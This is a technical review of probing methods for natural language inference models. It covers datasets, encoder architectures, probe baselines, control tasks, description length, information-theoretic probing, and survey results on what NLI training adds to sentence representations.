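# Probing natural language inference models: what their internal representations reveal and what probe accuracy cannot show

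## Background: inference models, their representations and probes

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A system assigns each pair one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise does neither. An older name for the task is recognising textual entailment. Some papers use NLI to abbreviate native language identification, the unrelated task of guessing a writer's mother tongue.

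Most NLI systems of the past decade are neural networks. They represent each word or sentence as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and nobody can tell by inspection what linguistic information those numbers hold. A common way to find out is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the sentence from the vector alone. If the probe does well on sentences it has not seen, the vector must hold information that correlates with the property. Probing is easy to carry out, but it is much harder to say what a high score establishes about the NLI model, and researchers argue about this in much of the literature on probing these models.

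### The task and its two main datasets

Two collections supply most of the training data. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, presented the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), 570,152 sentence pairs in which crowdworkers wrote hypotheses to go with the captions of photographs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, followed with MultiNLI, about 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten genres of written and spoken American English, among them telephone calls, government reports and travel guides. The instructions to the SNLI crowdworkers included an example of each label for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

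| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Dogs are animals and fields are outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The same dogs cannot run and sit at once. |

The contradiction label depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same situation. Without it, one pair of dogs could be running while another pair sits. Similarly, Bowman and colleagues note that a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both refer to the same boat. SNLI applies this convention by having both sentences describe the same photograph. Even so, when five people labelled the same pair, all five agreed in 58% of cases and at least three agreed in 98%. An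 NLI label in these corpora is therefore the majority judgment of ordinary readers, who draw on a fair amount of common sense.

### Two ways to build an NLI model

Every model discussed here has an encoder, which turns text into vectors, and a much smaller classification head, which turns those vectors into a label. The designs differ in when they combine information from the two sentences.

In the older design, one encoder processes the premise and hypothesis separately, producing vectors u and v. The model then concatenates u, v, their element-wise product u∗v and their difference. The product is large where both vectors have large values in the same position, and the difference is near zero where they agree, so the head receives some ready-made comparisons. This combination goes back to *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching* (2015). Conneau, Kiela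 and colleagues used it, with the absolute difference |u−v|, to compare seven encoders on SNLI in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017). The best was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that runs over the words in both directions. For each position in the sentence vector, it kept the highest value that any word produced. Its sentence vectors had 4,096 numbers, and the whole model labelled 84.5% of the SNLI test pairs correctly.

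The encoder processes each sentence separately, so u can hold information only about the premise and v only about the hypothesis. Any computation of the relation between them happens in the head. A probe on u therefore tests for properties of a single sentence.

Transformers process the two sentences together from the first layer. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) packs the premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a separator between them and a special classification token, CLS, at the front. At each layer (12 in the smaller version, 24 in the larger), every token's vector takes in information from all the other tokens in both sentences. The head takes C, the last layer's vector at the CLS position, and computes the label probabilities as softmax(CWᵀ), where the matrix W has one row per label and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For three labels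 and the smaller model's 768-number vectors, W has 2,304 entries, compared with 110 million parameters in the encoder. The larger model reached 86.7% on MultiNLI, compared with about 72% for the strongest baseline in the paper that introduced the corpus.

Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, to fill in masked words and to judge whether one passage follows another. They then trained it on labelled NLI pairs. This second stage, fine-tuning, adjusts every parameter in the encoder as well as the new head. Sentence encoders of the older design were also partly pretrained, since they usually started from word vectors already trained on a large corpus. In both designs, the representations reflect at least two rounds of training.

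The CLS vector is the natural place to probe, since the head receives nothing else. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, probe there because changing that vector permits conclusions about the head alone. But the CLS vector may give an incomplete picture of the encoder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that other tokens and earlier layers hold useful information that the CLS vector lacks.

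### The probing procedure

Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the procedure a notation that makes its parts easy to keep separate. Let f be the NLI model and f(x) the vector it computes for an input x at some chosen layer. Let z be the property of interest. Then:

1. Train f on its own task, or take a model that someone else has trained, and freeze it. Nothing that happens later changes its weights.
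2. Run a fresh set of sentences through f and store the vector f(x) for each. Attach to each vector the correct value of z, which comes from human annotation or from a parser.
3. Train a second classifier g on part of this set to predict z from f(x). The probe g never has access to the sentence itself.
4. Measure the accuracy of g on the part that it was not trained on.

The simplest g is a linear classifier, which multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and picks the value of z with the highest score. Some researchers prefer a small network with a hidden layer, in case the vector encodes the property in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. The dataset used to train f may be quite different from the one used to train and test g. The resulting accuracy depends on the model, the probe and both datasets, though it is usually reported as if it were a property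 of the model alone.

A probe can be trained, for example, to predict the tense of a sentence's main verb, so that "She repaired the radio" counts as past and "She repairs radios" as present. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, built a dataset for this task from sentences in books, with 100,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, half in each tense. No main-verb form in the test sentences appears as a main verb in the training sentences, so a probe tested on "repaired" cannot have learned from training sentences that "repaired" means past. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, applied the task to sentence encoders trained on MultiNLI. Their probe, which had one hidden layer of 200 units, got about 82.5% right on vectors from a bidirectional LSTM that averages over the words.

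Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, compared with the probe's 82.5%. Conneau and colleagues report 56.5% for a classifier that uses only sentence length, and 77.7% for one that uses only statistics of which words occur, with no neural network. The word-based classifier does so well despite the careful split because verbs in a sentence tend to share a tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb is also the majority tense of the sentence, so it can usually be inferred from the other verbs. A linguist who checked 200 of the automatically produced labels agreed with 85% of them, which leaves little room above 82.5%. The probe is therefore close to the ceiling, but also less than five points above a method that uses no information about sentence structure. Researchers have since devised tools for interpreting such results, including control tasks and selectivity, a score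 that compares a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on randomly assigned labels.

### Why NLI attracts this work

In theory, NLI is close to an ideal test of representations. Williams and colleagues argued that the only hard machine-learning problem a system must solve to succeed at NLI is representing what sentences mean, including their quantifiers, tense, modality and ambiguity. If so, a model with a high NLI score should have good representations, and there would be little need to examine them directly.

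That argument fails because models can reach a high score in easier ways. Conneau and colleagues note that checking for negation words already gives good accuracy on SICK, an earlier entailment dataset. On SNLI, Bowman and colleagues trained a classifier on surface features such as sentence length, word overlap and pairs of words across the two sentences. It reached 78.2%, not far below the neural encoders of two years later. The problem comes partly from how the data was collected. In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) point out that crowdworkers who may write any hypothesis they like are under no pressure to write logically complex ones. Benchmark accuracy alone cannot distinguish a model that represents the relevant distinctions from one that uses a statistical substitute, which is a reason to examine the vectors.

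It is then hard to know which properties to look for. Tense plausibly matters to some inferences, but nobody can specify how it should affect the label on an arbitrary MultiNLI pair. For one family of inferences, however, it is possible to specify how the relevant properties should affect the label.

### Natural logic: an inference whose ingredients are known

*Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which "I did not eat any fruit for breakfast" entails "I did not eat any raspberries for breakfast". Without the negation, the inference runs the other way, so having eaten raspberries entails having eaten fruit, but not vice versa. The two sentences in each pair differ in a single word, and the answer depends on whether the sentences are negated and on the fact that raspberries are a kind of fruit.

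One fact is the lexical relation between the swapped words, that is, whether the word in the premise is more specific than its replacement, more general, or unrelated. The other is the monotonicity of the context, meaning the rest of the sentence with a blank where the word goes. Write c(X) for the sentence that results from putting X into the context c, and X ⊑ Y for "every X is a Y". The context is upward monotone if X ⊑ Y guarantees that c(X) entails c(Y), so that entailment follows the direction of generality. It is downward monotone if X ⊑ Y guarantees that c(Y) entails c(X), so that entailment runs against it. Together they fix the label:

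| Word in premise → word in hypothesis | Upward context ("I ate …") | Downward context ("I did not eat any …") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More specific → more general (raspberries → fruit) | Entailment | Non-entailment |
| More general → more specific (fruit → raspberries) | Non-entailment | Entailment |
| Unrelated (raspberries → bread) | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |

This kind of test has only two labels because it does not separate neutral from contradiction. When negation is the only operator that can appear, the label is the lexical relation if there is no negation and the reverse of that relation if there is, according to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Verbs follow the same pattern as nouns. In an example from *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020),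 "dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance".

Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, trace this kind of reasoning, which replaces one term with another, to Aristotle. It is now called natural logic because it works directly on sentences without translating them into a formal language. MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, turned it into a procedure for NLI. Their system breaks the path from premise to hypothesis into single edits, predicts a lexical relation for each, and adjusts that relation as it passes up through the structure of the sentence.

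The adjustment is the hard part because monotonicity depends on much more than the word "not". Yanaka and colleagues list downward operators among verbs ("deny", "avoid"), adverbs ("rarely"), prepositions ("without") and conditionals ("if"). A determiner's two arguments can differ in direction. "Every" is downward for the noun it attaches to and upward for the verb phrase, so "Every person bought a movie ticket" entails "Every young person bought a ticket". Operators can also combine. "All workers joined" is downward in "workers", but adding "not" reverses the direction, so "Not all workers joined" is upward. Some expressions, such as "exactly three", permit inference in neither direction. To handle monotonicity correctly, a model has to identify the operators and which parts of the sentence they apply to.

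A model that skips this step and looks only at the swapped words will still be right whenever the context is upward. According to *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021), models trained on the standard benchmarks tend to do this, treating downward contexts as upward and so giving the opposite label.

Natural logic gives researchers two properties to probe for and specifies exactly how each should affect the answer. Rozanova and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that earlier experiments on linguistic properties lacked such a specification, so when a property had no effect on a model's answers, nobody could tell whether the model had ignored it or the method had failed. These tests swap one phrase at a time in contexts of known monotonicity, which covers only a small part of what the MultiNLI pairs require. A correct label also does not prove that a model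 followed the rule, since an unrelated regularity in the data might lead to the same label. Rozanova and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely in a model whose vectors also separate the two properties cleanly.

### Three claims that a probe result might support

When a probe predicts a property from an NLI model's vectors with high accuracy, readers may take the result as support for different claims, and papers have not always said which one they meant. Belinkov found that early papers referred to the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these terms, and sometimes concluded that the model relied on what the probe had found.

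The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the vectors. Probe accuracy is appropriate evidence for this if it beats suitable baselines, and the tense probe above shows how much that comparison matters. However, a failed probe does not show that the information is missing, because the probe may be too simple to recover it.

A stronger claim is that training on NLI caused the model to represent the property. Probe accuracy on the trained model cannot support this claim, however high it is, because the property may have been present before NLI training. The LSTM in the tense example began with pretrained word vectors, and the vector for "repaired" may well have encoded the past tense already. Ravichander and colleagues describe such experiments as probing two tasks at once, the NLI task and the one that produced the word vectors. To separate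 their effects, a researcher needs a second model for comparison, such as one never trained on NLI data, one that started from random word vectors, or one whose NLI training data made the property useless for the task.

The strongest claim, and usually the one people care about, is that the model uses the property to choose its labels. Probing does not test this claim, because once the researcher has frozen f and extracted its vectors, g is trained on them without involving the head or its answers. The probe might therefore succeed on information that the head never uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state the present consensus in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. They count "the model uses P" among the inappropriate conclusions from a probe, and they recommend probing mainly as a source of hypotheses for experiments that intervene on the model.

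In an intervention, researchers change the information in the vector, pass the altered vector to the rest of the model and record any change in the label. Natural logic gives a specific prediction for the result. For example, a good model labels the pair "I ate raspberries" and "I ate fruit" as entailment. If the model uses monotonicity, changing only the vector's encoding of the context from upward to downward should change the label to non-entailment. There is no such prediction for tense, however accurate the probe is.

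## How to tell whether a probe's score reflects the model

A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, so it can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the encoder has learned. The usual example is part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe that can recognise a word from its vector can memorise the tags of common words in training and repeat them at test time. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) state more generally that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that preserve all the information in the input.

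Researchers developed most of the remedies on tasks like this one, using general-purpose encoders rather than NLI models. Some carry over to NLI better than others, mainly because an NLI probe often has to label a whole sentence or sentence pair instead of a word.

### Word vectors and random encoders as baselines

The simplest remedy is to run the same probe on vectors that ought to be worse. Static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, show how far the probe gets from the word alone. An encoder with random weights above its word vectors shows how far it gets from the architecture without the training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, tried both with ELMo, a pretrained recurrent encoder that came shortly before BERT. ELMo's layer 0 holds word vectors, and the two layers above it mix in information from the rest of the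 sentence. For the random version, Voita and Titov kept layer 0 and randomised everything above it. Their probes reached these accuracies (in per cent):

| Task | Word vectors (layer 0) | Layer 1, random | Layer 1, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Dependency labels (e.g. subject of a verb) | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Constituent labels (e.g. noun phrase) | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
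| Semantic roles (e.g. agent) | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |

The random layer has learned nothing about English, but it blends neighbouring words into each vector. That blending alone accounts for more than two-thirds of the trained layer's gain in score over the word vectors on dependency labels, but only about a sixth on constituent labels. The trained layer's score on constituent labels is therefore much stronger evidence of the effect of training.

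These baselines can mislead when one encoder preserves the identity of words better than another. Using a linear probe for parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang got 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors and 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. They suspected that the gap was small because the probe on the untrained network relied more on memorised words, not because training had contributed almost nothing to that layer, and they devised a way to check.

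### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it fixed wherever the word appears. "Raspberries" might count as a past-tense verb throughout. Hewitt and Liang drew the tags from the same 45 as the real task, in similar proportions. Since the random tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The best achievable score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance on the rest. Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. For ELMo's first layer, the calculation runs as follows:

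| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. It could have got most of its 97.3% by memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it lowered selectivity slightly, to 4.1.

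Selectivity also distinguishes the two encoders, which accuracy could not do. The linear probe's selectivity is 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, so its 96.6% accuracy on the second layer depends less on word identity than its accuracy on the untrained network does.

Those figures imply that the same linear probe scores 75.7% on random tags with the untrained network and 65.2% with the second layer. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone.

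Control tasks are difficult to use for NLI because, as Belinkov points out, they suit properties of words, and it is less clear how to build them for properties of sentences. Words recur, while most premise–hypothesis pairs occur once. If a researcher gives each pair its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new pairs, so the control is trivially easy to beat. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the shuffled-label control stayed near chance, but the probes beat a classifier that used only the words of the text across most layers in only three of five language models. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has trained on a benchmark, requires both kinds of control: randomised labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences.

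Another solution is to assign random labels to a recurring unit other than words, one that the probe might use as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes internal states taken from different positions in a language model's written reasoning. Position alone predicts part of the outcome, so one of its controls gives each position a random label, shared by all states at that position. In natural-logic data, the recurring unit is the sentence context, which appears with many different word pairs. Training a monotonicity probe on random labels, one per context, would measure how well it can memorise contexts.

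### Description length

Voita and Titov replace accuracy with a measure that also counts the effort needed to reach it. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are K equally likely labels, each takes log₂ K bits to send. If both have the same probe, a label to which it assigns probability p takes only −log₂ p bits, so labels that the probe predicts correctly and confidently take few bits. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the measure must also count the bits needed to give him one.

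The online code solves this by splitting the data into S blocks. Alice sends the t₁ labels of the first block at full price. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. Write Yᵢ and Xᵢ for the labels and vectors in block i, and pᵢ for the probe trained on the first i blocks. The total length is

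L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(Yᵢ₊₁ | Xᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to S − 1.

Suppose 16 sentences, each in the past or present tense, are split into blocks of 4, 4 and 8. Sending the tense labels without a probe takes 16 bits. With encoder A, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 in the third. With encoder B, that probability is still at chance, 0.5, in the second block and reaches 0.8 in the third.

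| | Block 1 (4 labels) | Block 2 (4 labels) | Block 3 (8 labels) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder A | 4 bits | 4 × 0.152 = 0.6 | 8 × 0.074 = 0.6 | 5.2 bits |
| Encoder B | 4 bits | 4 × 1 = 4 | 8 × 0.322 = 2.6 | 10.6 bits |

Both probes have 100% accuracy on the last block, since 0.8 and 0.95 are both above one half. B's code is still twice as long, because its probe needed more examples and ended up giving the correct labels lower probability.

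Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but they took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real tags. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings, and codelength did so in none. A second method, the variational code, also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and prunes units that add more bits than they save. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

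Description length thus exposes memorisation without a search for the right probe size, and it widens the gap between trained and random encoders. Encoding the constituent labels took 1,081 kilobits with the random encoder's first layer and 570 with the trained encoder's. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series model, combines description length with control tasks, where a good probe should compress the real labels but not the random ones. Like accuracy, though, description length depends on the probe and the datasets, and a short code may reflect a property that is merely correlated with the one being probed.

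### How powerful should a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes, as does the common intuition that a linear classifier can only detect what the encoder already represents explicitly, while a larger network might learn to compute the property itself. But a simple probe can miss information that is there. On the task of finding which word each word depends on, their probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for the simpler bilinear probe.

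Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simplicity altogether. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which seeing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty in bits before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly. But a probe's cross-entropy H_q(T | R), its average cost in bits per label, cannot be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error. It follows that

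I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

A better probe has a lower cross-entropy and so gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, whatever its size, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the property.

For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags, H(T), was 3.61 bits. The best probe on a multilingual version of BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the vectors hold at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. The best probe on fastText, a set of static word vectors, left 0.39 bits, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T). BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages tested. In theory it should never do worse, because its vector for a word also determines which word it is. The cases where it did worse therefore reflect imperfect probes and limited training data.

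The same framework implies that a perfect probe would give the same score to every encoder that maps different sentences to different vectors. Processing a sentence S cannot create information about it, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)). If BERT gives different sentences different vectors, which is almost certain if one ignores rounding, then one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, and the two quantities are equal. This argument does not depend on training, so it applies equally to an encoder with random weights that keeps sentences distinct. The perfect probe's score would therefore describe the language rather than the encoder. An NLI model that ignores negation completely could still hold, in this sense, all the information its premises contain about their monotonicity.

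Encoders differ in how easily a probe of a given kind, with a given amount of data, can extract the property. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. Description length is one such definition, and choosing a linear probe is a cruder one. One reason to use a linear probe on the CLS vector of a BERT-style NLI model is that the classification head is also linear, so the probe finds information in a form the head could use.

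The two sides disagree more about probes than about controls. Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They prefer to compare the representation with a degraded version of itself, such as the static vector for the same word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows mathematically and experimentally that controlling the labels is equivalent to controlling the representations when the control is randomised.

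### Neighbouring words

A probe restricted to one word's vector can often identify neighbouring words, so it may be able to work out relations between words itself. Many researchers had assumed it could not, and took success on a syntactic task to mean that the encoder had already worked them out. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained probes to name a word's neighbours from its vector alone, using 43,124 training examples and a vocabulary of 8,282 words. From BERT's best layers, the probes identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%. They identified words three positions away 14.7% of the time, compared with about 6% from the layer of plain word vectors.

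A syntactic probe could succeed by recovering nearby words from a vector and learning the grammar itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that none of the usual baselines can rule it out. Static vectors contain no information about neighbouring words, and control tasks test only memorisation. Random encoders do retain information about neighbours, but a trained encoder may compress it better. For example, a probe on the vector for "eat" in "I did not eat any fruit" might detect a downward context by recovering the nearby "not", even if the model does not represent monotonicity.

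They also checked whether restricting the probe helps. If BERT encoded syntax directly, its advantage over plain word vectors should be greatest when the probe has few examples to learn from. But in predicting dependency labels, the word vectors did better than BERT's sixth layer with up to 1,024 training examples, perhaps because simple cases, such as an article attached to its noun, are easiest to learn from the words themselves. With ELMo, the word vectors beat the first layer on small training sets once each vector was joined to a copy of itself, which adds no information. Online codelength also favors vectors that a probe can learn from with few examples, so differences in vector size may distort its comparisons too.

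### Repeated test items

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) attribute much of the problem to the data. In edge probing tests, a probe receives the model's vectors for one or two spans of text and predicts a label, such as the grammatical relation between them. Across 17 datasets, they measured the share of test items that a classifier could label just by recalling the training data. The share was 98% in one part-of-speech dataset and 71% in one for named entities, but only 3% in one for semantic relations.

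They then removed those items and compared pretrained BERT with a randomly initialised copy, using a linear probe. On the remaining part-of-speech items, accuracy was 81.6% for the pretrained model and 17.4% for the random one. On named entities, it was 88.0% for the pretrained model and 35.8% for the random one. They conclude that repeated items largely explain why random encoders had scored so well, and that measuring description length may be unnecessary on large datasets.

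The filtering clearly deals with memorisation, but the comparison is more lenient than Voita and Titov's because Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised all of BERT, including its word vectors, while Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained ones. Some of the large gap may therefore come from the word vectors rather than from BERT's use of context. The filtering also does not address the context-only hypothesis. On one test of whether two words are syntactically linked at all, the linear probe still scored almost the same on the pretrained model (64.5%) as on the random one (63.1%).

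### Predicting the representation from the properties

Correlated properties remain a problem for every method so far. If word identity and part of speech are correlated, a probe for one will partly detect the other. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the procedure with an encoding probe, a linear regression that predicts the model's vectors from a set of known features. They measure the share of variance the regression leaves unexplained, then remove one group of features, refit and measure again. The increase in unexplained variance shows what that group contributes beyond the others.

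For BERT, the features were a static vector for each word and syntactic facts about it, including its part of speech, grammatical relation and depth in the parse tree. Removing either group left more variance unexplained, and removing the word vectors had the larger effect. BERT's apparent encoding of syntax therefore does not come only from which word is present. It could still come from the neighbouring words, since the regression did not include them as features.

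Their speech experiments show that a probe can decode information that accounts for very little of a representation. In a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers with above-baseline accuracy. Yet removing the phonetic features from the regression made almost no difference to how much of the variance in those layers it explained, while removing speaker identity left nearly all the variance unexplained.

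Shen and colleagues caution that the result depends on which features the researcher includes and how fully each group of features describes its property, and that the method is observational. The size of a property's contribution to the variance does not show whether the model uses that property. An NLI head can, for example, rely on a direction in which the vectors hardly vary. Selectivity, codelength and all the baselines above have the same limit, because none of them involves the model's answers.

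## Surveys of linguistic properties in NLI-trained models

A survey runs the same set of probes on many models, so that an NLI-trained model's scores can be compared with those of models with other training or none. The main surveys were published between 2018 and 2022 and covered recurrent sentence encoders at first, then BERT and its immediate successors. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are best read as a historical record of how NLI training affected them.

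### Ten properties of a sentence

The tense task described earlier is one of ten probing tasks that Conneau and colleagues built. They trained three encoder architectures on several tasks, including NLI, translation and parsing, and compared them with untrained versions. The NLI encoders learned from about a million SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, and the translation encoders from about two million sentences of European Parliament proceedings. All the encoders used the same frozen, pretrained word vectors, so even the untrained ones, whose own weights were random, started with a good deal of information.

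The table gives probe accuracies, in per cent, for the bidirectional LSTM that keeps the highest value in each position. The word-vector column gives results for a baseline that averages the word vectors over the sentence.

| Property | Chance | Word vectors | Untrained | NLI | English–French translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence length, in six bins | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 71.7 | 80.1 |
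| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 58.3 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 41.6 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 81.9 |
| Two adjacent words swapped or not | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 80.7 | 90.3 |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 89.1 |
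| A noun or verb replaced or not | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| Two joined clauses in original order or not | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 66.8 | 75.4 |

The untrained encoder beats the NLI-trained one on all ten properties. The plain average of the word vectors also beats the NLI-trained encoder on word content, tense and subject number. In this architecture, NLI training made tense and subject number slightly harder to decode, but someone who saw only the NLI column would probably conclude that it teaches an encoder about both.

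Some of the untrained encoder's success is hard to explain, such as how well it detects replaced words, a task on which the average of the word vectors is barely above chance. The untrained encoder's probe labelled 83% of the sentences as altered when only about half were, and Conneau and colleagues could find no clear reason for its mistakes.

The effect of NLI training also depends on the architecture. In a convolutional encoder, the training raised the scores on nine of the ten properties and lowered only the score for sentence length, from 90.3% to 73.8%. In an LSTM that keeps its final state instead of the highest values, it raised six scores and lowered four. All three encoders had similar accuracy on NLI itself, between 83.5% and 85.3%. Even within this one study, then, there is no general answer to whether NLI training adds linguistic information to an encoder or removes it.

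The translation encoder scored higher than the NLI encoder on nine properties, but trailed it by 29 points on the tenth, word content. Yet the NLI encoder was more useful for most other tasks. On the entailment dataset SICK, a classifier using its vectors reached 84.5%, compared with 79.3% for the translation encoder and 80.8% for the untrained one. The NLI encoder was also the best of the three at predicting the sentiment of film reviews.

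Conneau and colleagues then correlated the probe scores with performance on downstream tasks, across more than 40 kinds of sentence vector. Word content correlated positively with every task, and sentence length correlated negatively with most. After word content, the replaced-word and clause-order probes, which require the most semantic knowledge, correlated with the most tasks. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the tasks may need little abstract knowledge, since knowing which words a sentence contains already helps a great deal. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Encoders that preserve words well may also differ in other ways, and a correlation across encoders does not show what any one classifier relied on.

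### Function words

None of the ten tasks tests words like "not", "some" and "below", although much of a sentence's logical content depends on them. *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2019) introduces nine tasks for such words, with 3,544 examples in all. The examples are altered sentences from existing collections, labeled by human annotators. In four tasks, the probe classifies sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. The other five use premise–hypothesis pairs. For example, "This is a common problem" entails "This is not an uncommon issue we are facing", but adding "not" to the premise removes the entailment.

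They gave every encoder the same architecture, a two-layer bidirectional LSTM, and varied only the training task. Besides NLI, there were six: language modelling, translation, predicting the next sentence, matching captions to images, predicting the connective between two clauses, and supertagging, which assigns each word a detailed grammatical category. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Task | Format | Untrained | NLI | Best of the other six |
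| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | NLI | 55 | 59 | 56 |
| Spatial expressions | NLI | 54 | 62 | 55 |
| Quantifiers | NLI | 62 | 65 | 61 |
| Prepositions | NLI | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| Comparatives | NLI | 48 | 53 | 56 (translation) |
| Conjunctions | Acceptability | 53 | 68 | 63 |
| Question words | Acceptability | 51 | 55 | 67 (language modelling) |
| Articles | Acceptability | 59 | 61 | 72 (language modelling) |
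| Sentence boundaries | Acceptability | 51 | 62 | 82 (supertagging) |

NLI training gives the best results on four of the five tasks in NLI format, but on only one of the four acceptability tasks. The design of the probes may have contributed to this difference. For the acceptability tasks, Kim and colleagues trained a small network on about 400 examples. For the NLI tasks, the probe was itself an NLI model, trained on MultiNLI, with its own recurrent layer and an attention mechanism to compare the two sentences. The NLI encoder had already been trained on the same pairs, which suited it to this probe. No other combination of encoder and probe shared training data.

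A probe of this size can also learn most of the task itself. On MultiNLI's development set, it reached 73.8% with an untrained encoder and 75.6% with the NLI-trained one. With a gap of only 1.8 points, the probe is not very sensitive to differences between encoders.

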